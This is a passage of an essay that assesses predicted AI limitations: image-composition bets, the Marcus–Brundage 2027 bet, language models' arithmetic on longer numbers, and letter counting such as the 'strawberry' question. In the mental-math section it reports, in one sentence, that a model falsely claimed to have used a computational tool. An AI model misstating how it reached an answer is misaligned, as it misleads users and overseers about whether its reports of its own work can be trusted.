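Alexander claimed victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten. Google's Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he judged that it got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. His readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff mark the images, and they passed only the cat, because the bell was not clearly a bell, the robot hardly looked like a farmer, and the ball looked more orange than red. Although the rule had been written in advance, it left enough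 room for interpretation that the same pictures scored 3 from Alexander and 1 from Chen's staff. Alexander withdrew the claim.

Optimists also got the date wrong. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the community forecast a 90% chance of a win that satisfied Chen by the end of 2023. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts when Surge AI's staff tested it in January 2024. A year later, a LessWrong reader gave Google's newer model four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*.

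On the day itself, the generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, also reports that GPT-4o could not get it quite right when Alexander asked for a single picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once.

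In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that image generators had mastered composition. He pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years and that developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He also reported a success on a new prompt much like Alexander's, a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball. That success makes it unlikely that OpenAI had fixed only the five public prompts. The evidence fits an ability that works for a few objects and fails as the number of details grows, which would count as "partly dissolved" under the four verdicts.

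Image models have since improved. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A horse riding an astronaut was one of Marcus's challenges in 2022, though one picture doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Marcus has offered a new bet that simple counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

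Vitor was wrong about the date and, as far as five prompts define it, about the ability. Image generators passed the test before anyone had built a general human-level intelligence. But Alexander was wrong about how they would do it. DALL-E 3, the model he had named, failed the test, and OpenAI made GPT-4o's generator by building image-making into a language model rather than by enlarging DALL-E 2.

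### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. But both men have promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

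Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, leave the verdict to a panel of judges. The ten tasks must not need ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. The judges will decide whether a task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. Marcus's running score instead counts only tasks that have been done. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (September 2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

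| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Unsolved by Marcus's count; the terms set no pass mark |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Unsolved by Marcus's count; the terms set no pass mark here either |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Unsolved by Marcus's count; he says models still make things up |
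| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Strong results on small original games, weak ones on a long board game |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing a case | Unsolved by Marcus's count |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Agents write programs of this size; the obstacle is "bug-free" |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help | Unsolved by Marcus's count; depends on the judges' taste |
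| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | The same |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help | Major mathematical results; the amount of human help is in dispute |
| 10. Turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Computer-checked versions of very hard proofs exist; the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers |

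Much will depend on the judges, as Task 4 shows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and 99% with different supporting software. Two months earlier, before Astra was released, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had described a test in which models played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. A judge could reasonably ask for more than small puzzles before ruling that a model has met the standard of "almost any new video game".

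For task 9, the obvious candidate is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean have verified the proof, and that the week before it appeared, forecasters still did not expect one until 2035. Marcus called the result amazing but stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge guided the work for months. If so, the proof fails the condition of "little or no human involvement". Results that models reached with less guidance may fit better, if the judges accept mathematics as science.

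Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks, and three of them require a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel, so he would lose if AI did everything on the list except those three. Soon after the bet was made, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. On a related question, they gave a 99% chance that an AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. Evidently, many of them doubted the deadline or the prize-winning tasks more than the everyday ones.

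The bet has a year left, and neither man has lost. A narrow defeat for Brundage would show that he was wrong about the date, but it would be little evidence about whether the abilities are possible. The bet cannot settle the argument about method, because it allows any kind of AI system. Marcus has already said that Astra's use of compact symbolic notes about a game's state vindicates his long campaign for symbolic models of the world. If Astra's successors pass eight tasks, he could lose the bet and still argue that he was right about how to build them.

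### Who agrees to bet

A bet needs two people who disagree sharply and both expect to win, so bets over-represent confident people. Brundage, for example, gave ten-to-one odds. Alexander refused Marcus's bet on GPT-4 because he expected to lose it, and Marcus stayed out of the image bet because he thought its terms were stupid. Some of the boldest forecasters don't bet at all. Elon Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and in August 2026 that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he offered Musk a million-dollar bet each time and got no reply. People who say that a machine will never do something rarely appear in the sample either, because their claim has no date on which a bet could be settled.

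Before Minerva, at least one person had told the MATH team that their dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond any model, but no machine-learning researcher had registered a numerical forecast that Steinhardt could score. The experts who did register forecasts in 2022 did better than the general forecasters. Steinhardt suspects this was partly because experts willing to commit themselves are more likely to be right, and partly because people think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark.

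Scoring many forecasters at once reduces the problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by several groups with 18 months of results. Forecasters with the best records on world politics had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The comparison covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. On one test in Steinhardt's 2021 contest, however, image classifiers improved more slowly than forecast at recognising pictures altered to fool them.

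## Arithmetic, tested with longer and longer numbers

Arithmetic allows finer measurement than most bets and forecasts, which test several abilities at once and give one result on one date. A program can generate as many new problems as a researcher wants, mark the answers without dispute and make the problems harder one digit at a time. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, so a model is very unlikely to have seen most of the products in ordinary text. Researchers can look for the length at which a model starts to fail and check whether later models fail at the same length.

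### What people claimed

In an appendix to their 2020 paper on form and meaning, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" and printed five random continuations. Four gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth turned into a story. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that has learned only from text.

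This is a fair report on GPT-2, though the bare prompt could begin a story as easily as an arithmetic problem, and several of the continuations read like dialogue from a novel. The words "any pure LM" make it a claim that no pure language model can do the task.

A counterexample had been public since May 2020, about two months before the conference where Bender and Koller presented their paper. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported the model's scores on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, using 2,000 random problems of each kind. The prompts had the form "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A:". GPT-3 had to answer immediately with exactly the right number, without tools. Some prompts began with one or 50 solved problems, which showed the task but no working.

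| Problem | No example | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |

Memorisation could explain the 100% score on the top row, since there are only 10,000 possible two-digit sums, but it does not explain the results for three-digit sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit sums in their test, in two common notations, and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers were also often what a person gets by forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating the sums and making mistakes.

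The same experiment is unusually clear evidence that size can remove a limitation, because Brown and colleagues tested eight models that differed mainly in size. With 50 examples, accuracy on two-digit addition rose only from 2% for the smallest model, with 0.125 billion weights, to 12% for the one with 6.7 billion. Extending this trend with the kind of straight line that Hendrycks and colleagues drew for MATH would have put the full GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, at about 20%. It scored 100%, and the model with 13 billion weights scored 55.5%.

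Later claims concerned longer numbers and multiplication. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained models to add and subtract, then tested them on numbers of different lengths from those in the training examples. The models failed, and the researchers made a hedged forecast about larger models of the same kind, writing that this appeared to be a problem that "neither larger models, more compute, nor more data can solve".

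*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to split numbers into digits before calculating. It did very well on four- and five-digit problems, where the far larger GPT-3 had done badly. The paper concludes that such models can learn addition and subtraction but that multiplication needs "a higher level of reasoning".

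In October 2024 Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, said in the university's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that GPT-4o, then among the best models, struggled even with four-digit multiplication, and that the new reasoning model o1 struggled beyond nine digits. In the full interview, published as AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), he said that a school pupil who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily go on to ten, but a language model trained to multiply numbers of up to nine digits "typically cannot generalize to ten-digit multiplication".

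### One product by hand

Long multiplication shows why products are so much harder than sums. Take 34 × 59. Each digit of one number has to meet each digit of the other, which gives four small products, called partial products. The columns then work out as follows:

- Units: 4 × 9 = 36. Write 6 and carry 3.
- Tens: 3 × 9 + 4 × 5 = 47, and the carried 3 makes 50. Write 0 and carry 5.
- Hundreds: 3 × 5 = 15, and the carried 5 makes 20. Write 0 and carry 2.
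- Thousands: only the carried 2 is left. Write 2.

The correct answer is 2006. If someone carries 2 instead of 3 from the units column, the tens come to 49 and the hundreds to 19, so the answer becomes 1996 and even the first digit is wrong.

A person doing arithmetic by hand works from right to left, so they know the carries before they write the leftmost digit. A language model that answers immediately writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for every carry in a single pass through its layers. If it is allowed to write out its working, it can work through the columns from right to left and then copy the result.

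In long multiplication, the number of single-digit products grows with the square of the numbers' length. Two-digit numbers need 4, four-digit numbers 16 and fifteen-digit numbers 225. Adding two numbers takes only one sum per column, and the carry is never more than 1.

The first digit of a product is often easy to estimate. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) gave two small Llama 2 models the problem 592 × 392, which equals 232,064. Both models correctly and confidently predicted that the answer starts with 2, which can be estimated from 600 × 400 = 240,000. The last digit is also easy, since it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The middle digits are the hardest because estimation is too coarse to determine them and they depend on many partial products.

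### Why a small network gets stuck

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the simplest case in which one training method fails and another works. They settled on multiplying two four-digit numbers with a two-layer transformer (transformers are the type of network inside nearly all language models). They trained two copies from scratch on the same 80,800 problems. They wrote every number with its units digit first, which made the task easier because carries then ran in the direction of writing.

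One copy learned from only the questions and answers, which is the standard method. It got fewer than 1% of products fully right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It learned the first three digits it wrote and the last one, but never the four between them. A network with twelve layers did no better.

The other copy was first trained on worked examples, which showed the partial products and running totals between each question and its answer. At every stage of training, the researchers deleted another eight tokens of this working, starting from the left, until only the question and answer remained. This copy then got all 1,000 test products right without writing out any working. Deng and colleagues had invented this method, which they call implicit chain of thought.

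Bai and colleagues then compared how the two networks worked internally. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one position in the text draw on earlier positions. In the successful network, the first layer used attention to pick out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions in the text. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieved the products for that digit's column.

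Two further checks supported this account. The researchers changed one digit of a question at a time and measured how the network's predictions for each digit of the answer shifted. In the successful network, the predictions for the middle digits shifted with every question digit that those answer digits depend on. In the failed network, some of those question digits had no effect. The researchers could also read the running total of each column, including the carry, from the successful network's internal numbers quite accurately, but much less accurately from the failed network's.

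So the standard method left the network in a local optimum, a state that no small adjustment improves. One plausible reason is that training proceeds by small adjustments, and a partly correct method barely improves the network's answers. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten partial products, and a network that has computed only nine of them still can't determine the digit.

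To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues went back to the standard method but also trained the network to predict the running total at each digit. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy.

The same small network scores either below 1% or near 100% depending on its training, so the experiment refutes the idea that four-digit multiplication is beyond this type of network. It is also evidence against the claim that multiplication needs some higher level of reasoning. It supports only the narrower claim that, with this amount of data and no hints, going from two layers to twelve does not help. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* goes much further, saying that a model without the right structure stays stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales", but the experiment did not go beyond twelve layers. Bai and colleagues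 themselves cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights that levelled off at 95%. They count it as a failure to master the task, but it would pass the 90% mark.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the distant links between digits come from writing the numbers in a line. If the partial products are laid out in a grid instead, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good argument that multiplication is not inherently difficult for neural networks, but it is less help to language models because they receive numbers in a line.

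### Sums of up to 100 digits

Ordinary training has long been enough for short sums. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on simple additions, and the models scored between 98.5% and 100%. All four were base models, with no fine-tuning for arithmetic or for following instructions, and they answered immediately. Three of them have between 7 and 9 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as GPT-3.

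The best evidence on long sums is *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026). They tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, and accuracy fell much further as the numbers grew.

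Two kinds of mistake account for most of the failures, making up 88% of them for Claude Opus 4.1, 63% for GPT-5 and 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 plus 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the answer starts 567900.

The way numbers are split into tokens seems to contribute to these errors. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter token at the end. The model was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, typically misaligned digits by three places. The Gemini models, which appear to use single-digit tokens, typically misaligned them by one. But models with single-digit tokens misaligned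 digits more often overall, so splitting numbers into single digits doesn't solve the problem.

The other common mistake is mishandling close carries. A column that adds up to 10 should produce a carry and one that adds up to 9 should not, but models confuse the two. About one column in five is a close case. Bie and colleagues found that, for several models, each close case had roughly the same independent chance of going wrong. If that chance is p, a sum with n close cases comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

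Suppose p is 1%. A five-digit sum has about one close case, so the model gets 99% of such sums right. A 100-digit sum has about twenty, so accuracy drops to 82%. Accuracy therefore falls with length even though the model is no worse at any single step. By the same formula, this model stays above 90% up to about 50 digits, and one with a tenth of the error rate does so up to about 500. Bie and colleagues think that scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem. For a model of this sort, however, steady improvement would keep increasing the length at which it fails, although it would still fail on long enough sums.

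The study does not state how much hidden reasoning the models could do before they answered. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so even when told to write just the answer, they may still have written out working that the user doesn't see. The results are therefore hard to count as evidence about either immediate answers or careful written working. They also don't test the forecast by Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, because outsiders don't know how long the numbers in these models' training data were.

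Bie and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro a second time with the ability to execute code, which none of the other systems had. It usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall well below 100%. It still made occasional mistakes when it added without a program or copied the result wrongly.

### Products answered at once

In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested immediate multiplication on every product in order of size, rather than on a sample, and noted where the first error came. He calls the largest size reached without an error the zero-error horizon. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, it was 126. The model got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. It had no tools and was told to answer with only the integer. These count here as immediate answers because Sato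 contrasts the runs with a separate version of GPT-5.2 that reasons in writing.

GPT-5.2's run of right answers is better evidence about the old claim than the wrong answer that ended it. GPT-5.2 got every two-digit product right without seeing any examples, while GPT-3 got 29.2% right after seeing 50. We can infer little from the horizon about how often the model fails just beyond it, because a single mistake among the 253 products whose larger number is 127 is enough to end the run. GPT-5.2 might get 99% of those products right, or 60%.

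Sato's results for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, show how far a horizon and an accuracy score can differ. The largest version, with 72 billion weights, got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right but made its first mistake at size 43. The horizon is the more useful warning for someone who plans to let a model handle money unsupervised, but accuracy is the right measure for deciding whether an ability exists at the 90% mark. A horizon also depends a good deal on luck and wording. Rewording the prompt moved the horizon of the 14-billion version from 26 to 43.

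The 7-billion-weight model in the same family got 93.2% of products up to 99 × 99 right with a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's weights, so the number of weights cannot explain its gain over GPT-3. Different training is the likely cause, though nobody has isolated which part of it mattered. Within the family, accuracy did increase with size, from 55% at half a billion weights to 98.6% at 32 billion, and then stopped rising.

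Sato argues that the larger versions calculate more and rely less on memory. The smallest was right more often on products that appear frequently in a large collection of web text, but this link had almost vanished in the largest. The share of wrong answers that missed by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% at half a billion weights to 90% at 72 billion. When a model answers 34 × 29 with 1006 instead of 986, it has the units digit right and has probably made a mistake in a carry. This evidence is indirect, since nobody looked inside the networks, but we wouldn't expect this pattern of errors from a model that had only memorised a table.

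Small models still fail at multiplication just beyond two digits. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five models, each with about 3 billion weights or fewer, on nearly 17,000 products. The models could use at most ten tokens per answer, which left no room for working. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of products of one- and two-digit numbers right but only 26.5% of three-digit products. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit products right and 2.6% of three-digit ones.

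The wrong answers were close to the right ones. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by only 1.1% on average, which fits the idea that estimation supplies the leading digits. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues had seen something similar in their successful network, which represented odd and even digits as separate groups. But Bolton and colleagues found no such pattern in the Llama and Gemma models, so it doesn't hold for all language models.

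None of these studies gives a leading model's accuracy on four-digit multiplication when it answers immediately. The older figures are low. In *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 study of how models combine steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit products to 4% on four-digit ones.

### Products with written working

Models handle much longer numbers when they write out their working. Deng said in an interview that o1 has difficulty beyond nine digits, compared with four for GPT-4o. The interview gives no scores and does not mention tools or whether GPT-4o also wrote out its working.

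A later study seems to contradict Deng's finding about the older model. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patil, Kumar and colleagues had seven models multiply step by step without tools. GPT-4o Mini, the smaller sibling of the model that struggled at four digits, scored 100% when multiplying eight-digit numbers. The difference is at least partly due to the marking. Deng required exact answers, but Patil and colleagues accepted any answer within 0.5% of the true value, so a sixteen-digit product could pass with only the first three or four digits correct. This made their test closer to a test of estimation for long numbers.

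Even with that allowance, all seven models scored zero on fifteen-digit products. Patil and colleagues attribute this to the 225 pairs of digits involved, which they call "far beyond any model's capacity". But they tested only small or older models, such as Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none of the leading reasoning models of April 2026, so their results can't support a claim about every model.

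Some of those newer models appear in *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026. It has seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The models could write out their working and apparently had no tools, though one falsely claimed to have used a "reliable computational tool". The results table in *Are LLMs any good at mental math* shows that in May 2025 the average score fell steadily as the numbers got longer, from 96% on the two-digit problem to 66% on the four-digit one, 10% on the seven-digit one and zero on the nine-digit one. OpenAI's reasoning models did best, with six out of seven correct.

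In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each multiplied all seven pairs correctly on each of five tries. Qwen 3.7 Plus made one mistake in 35 attempts, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10 of 35 right.

A marking error partly explains the jump from no model to three on the nine-digit product, apparently the clearest progress in the record. The exact answer has 18 digits, but the answer key was produced in JavaScript, a programming language that stores only about 16 reliably. The May 2025 key was therefore wrong, and a model that gave the exact product would have been marked wrong. The author corrected the key in 2026 but did not rerun the older models. Because of the error, the May 2025 results do not conflict with Deng's statement seven months earlier that o1's serious trouble began only beyond nine digits.

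Another weakness of the perfect scores is that each model's 35 answers were to only seven questions, asked five times each. Those questions had been online for a year. The longest is a well-known curiosity, with the digits running down in one number and up in the other, so its product might have been in a model's training data. It seems unlikely that three companies' models had all memorised the whole set, but the tester could easily have used new numbers.

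These results also fit GPT-5.2's failure on 127 × 82. The two tests turned out differently mostly because GPT-5.2 had to produce its answer at once, whereas GPT-5.5 could work through its nine-digit product one line at a time.

### Verdicts on addition and multiplication

| Claim | Conditions | Verdict | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three plus five" is beyond any model trained only on text (2020) | Immediate answer | Dissolved | None: GPT-3's results came first |
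| GPT-3 gets most two-digit products wrong (May 2020) | Immediate answer | Dissolved for later models | At most 52 months, to Qwen2.5 in September 2024 |
| Language models cannot multiply longer numbers | Immediate answer | Partly dissolved: shown only up to 126 × 126 | Still open |
| Language models cannot multiply nine-digit numbers | Written reasoning, no tools | Undecided: perfect scores, but on seven public questions | Still open |
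| Language models cannot add very long numbers | Tools allowed | Dissolved for sums of up to 100 digits | Under six years from GPT-3's scores |

The last row concerns the deployed system, program included, and not what the network can do by itself.

For products of more than nine digits, the only evidence is Deng's remark about o1 and a loosely graded test of older models. Testing a current reasoning model without tools on a few hundred random twelve-digit products, and counting only exact answers as correct, would show whether the difficulty Deng described remains.

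## Counting letters in words, tested on released models

The way text is cut into tokens contributes to misaligned sums and causes even more obvious trouble with spelling. The complaint dates from 2020, when Gwern tried GPT-3 on poetry, found that it hardly ever rhymed, and blamed its tokens. In their own tests that year, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 almost never recovered a word from its backwards spelling. The claim became famous in the summer of 2024, when people asked leading chatbots how many r's there are in "strawberry" and kept getting the answer "two".

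### Why a model has no direct view of letters

Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training. Most use byte-pair encoding, which, as Barolo explains, chooses chunks by how often they occur. The method starts with single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common words end up as one token or a few.

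GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as three tokens, *str*, *aw* and *berry*, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). An opening bracket before the word changes the first token to *(str*, and capital letters also change the tokens. The sixteen variants they list use 22 different tokens in total.

The network looks up each token's number in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. The token number for *berry* doesn't indicate that the chunk has five letters or that two of them are r's. To answer "three" immediately, the model must have learned from other text that *str* contains one r, *aw* none and *berry* two, and must then add 1 + 0 + 2 in a single pass through its layers.

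Models do learn some spelling, because people spell words out, misspell them and use related words that the tokenizer splits in different places. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much spelling 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights had learned. A probe, which is a simple statistical classifier, was trained to predict facts about a word's letters from the network's internal numbers, then tested on new words. In every model, the probe identified the first, last and most frequent letter better than predictors that saw only the word's length and an unordered list of its letters. About 70% of this extra information was already in the embeddings. However, the word's own tokens revealed almost nothing about its length.

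When a prompt asked about a word's letters, the network's late layers contained more information about them, and this effect grew with model size. So a model doesn't receive the letters directly but can still encode a fair amount of information about them. The probe can't show whether the model uses that information in its answer.

### Spelling the word out

Writing the word letter by letter avoids the problem. If a model first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter normally becomes its own token. The model still has to recall the spelling, but only one letter at a time. It can then keep a running count of the r's, which reaches one at the third letter, two at the eighth and three at the ninth.

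Spelling out the word works only if the model does it before giving a number. If the number comes first, the spelling helps only if the model then corrects itself. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a video from September in which ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" has three e's (it has four), spelled the word correctly, and still insisted on three. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode had been running an older model, not GPT-6.

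Rabe and colleagues trained two models with about 0.9 billion weights each on the same text, and in one of them they added each token's spelling to its embedding. This raised accuracy at counting a given letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Both models failed all 100 requests to reverse a word. Hidden letters therefore accounted for only part of the failure in these two models, though larger models might make better use of the spellings.

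### "Blueberry", asked 274 times

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users noticed that it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. Many commenters blamed tokenization, but one user had typed the word in several ways, including forms that the tokenizer would split into single letters, and got three every time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the software that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a question had been broken, which made the model seem "way dumber".

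An informal test that month used repeated sampling instead of screenshots. It covered ten models: three versions of GPT-5, two open models from OpenAI, two Claude models, two Gemini models and Kimi K2. The tester asked each model 100 times how many r's are in "strawberry" and 274 times how many b's are in "blueberry", with no further instructions.

On "strawberry", nine of the ten models were right every time, all except Gemini 2.5 Flash. On "blueberry", most again had perfect scores, including some that did no separate reasoning. A model that failed once in 90 tries would get 274 in a row right only about 5% of the time, so the models with perfect scores were very reliable on this word. GPT-5 Chat was wrong very often, and just as often when the tester called it directly, which rules out the broken switching software as the cause.

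The transcripts show why it matters whether a model spells the word before giving a total. Claude Sonnet 4 spelled the word, checked its nine letters one by one, then gave the total. GPT-5 Chat tended to begin with "three". Sometimes it then spelled the word and corrected itself, and sometimes it produced letters to fit the number, once writing "blueberrby". Reasoning didn't always help. One of OpenAI's open models wrote in its reasoning that the likely answer was 1 and never spelled the word.

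### Did developers train on the famous question?

On 28 April 2026 the official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the three r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that a user replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted one r in "cranberry", which also has three. The reporter then tried GPT-5.5, which got "strawberry" right but counted two r's in "cranberry". The announcement is a poor guide to when the limitation ended, since all three versions of GPT-5 had answered the strawberry question correctly 100 times out of 100 eight months earlier.

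These failures are single tries, but the contrast between the words is informative because each has one r near the start and two near the end, so a model that really counted should find them about equally hard. GPT-5 Chat showed the same contrast over hundreds of tries, with a perfect score on "strawberry" and a very poor one on "blueberry". Its wrong answer for "blueberry", three, is the number of r's in "strawberry", and it may have carried that number over.

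TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded specific cases. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the models had trained on the question in some form. By 2026 the question and its answer had been widely available online for nearly two years, so ordinary training could have had much the same effect as a deliberate fix.

Changing the word is a direct way to test for a memorised answer. "Strawberry" has three r's, so a model that repeats a stored answer will still give three when an r is added or removed. In November 2025 Rabe and colleagues found that the most advanced models counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but could still fail on slight variations. An extra r and a parenthesis were enough to make Gemini miscount, and they also found a failure on a made-up word.

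They picked these examples by hand from a few attempts. Misspelled words are also a flawed test because a model may treat the misspelling as a typing error and count the letters in the correctly spelled word. Invented words avoid this problem. Testing a few hundred of them, with correct answers spread evenly from zero to four, would give a success rate instead of anecdotes.

Memorizing one famous answer can't explain every success, though. Most of the models tested in August 2025 also made no mistakes on "blueberry", which became a popular question only that month, after developers had trained those models.

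### Counting letters and finding them

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 175,000 strings of four to ten characters drawn from ordinary text. Uzan and Pinter tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, and told them to reply with only the final number, so the scores are for immediate answers.

| Task | Example | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
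| Count one letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 89.45% | 77.34% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 65.51% | 47.96% |
| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | e in "cheese": 2 | 64.65% | 43.64% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 63.14% | 32.37% |

GPT-4o did best, with an overall average of 70.73%. DeepSeek-V3 came second with 57.18%.

Counting a letter, as in the strawberry question, was the easiest of the four tasks. It requires only the number of r's in each token, regardless of order. Finding the first e in "strawberry" requires knowing that *str* has three letters, that *aw* has two, and that e is the second letter of *berry*, which puts it at position 7. An error in any of these makes the answer wrong, and Acharya and colleagues found that a word's tokens carry very little information about length.

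On the two tasks that involved finding positions, GPT-4o found a letter less often when the token containing it was longer. Token length predicted its errors on these tasks better than any other property Uzan and Pinter measured, though the correlations were modest, at about −0.25. The number of tokens in a word made almost no difference. In counting, GPT-4o's accuracy depended most on how often the letter occurred, with more occurrences leading to lower accuracy.

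That makes the 89.45% less impressive than it looks. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" would probably score well. This may be why Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, by about ten points on this task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly gave the same count, typically 1, whatever the word, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Recent versions of all three scored close to 33% on that test, which is what random guessing would give.

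### Real words against random strings

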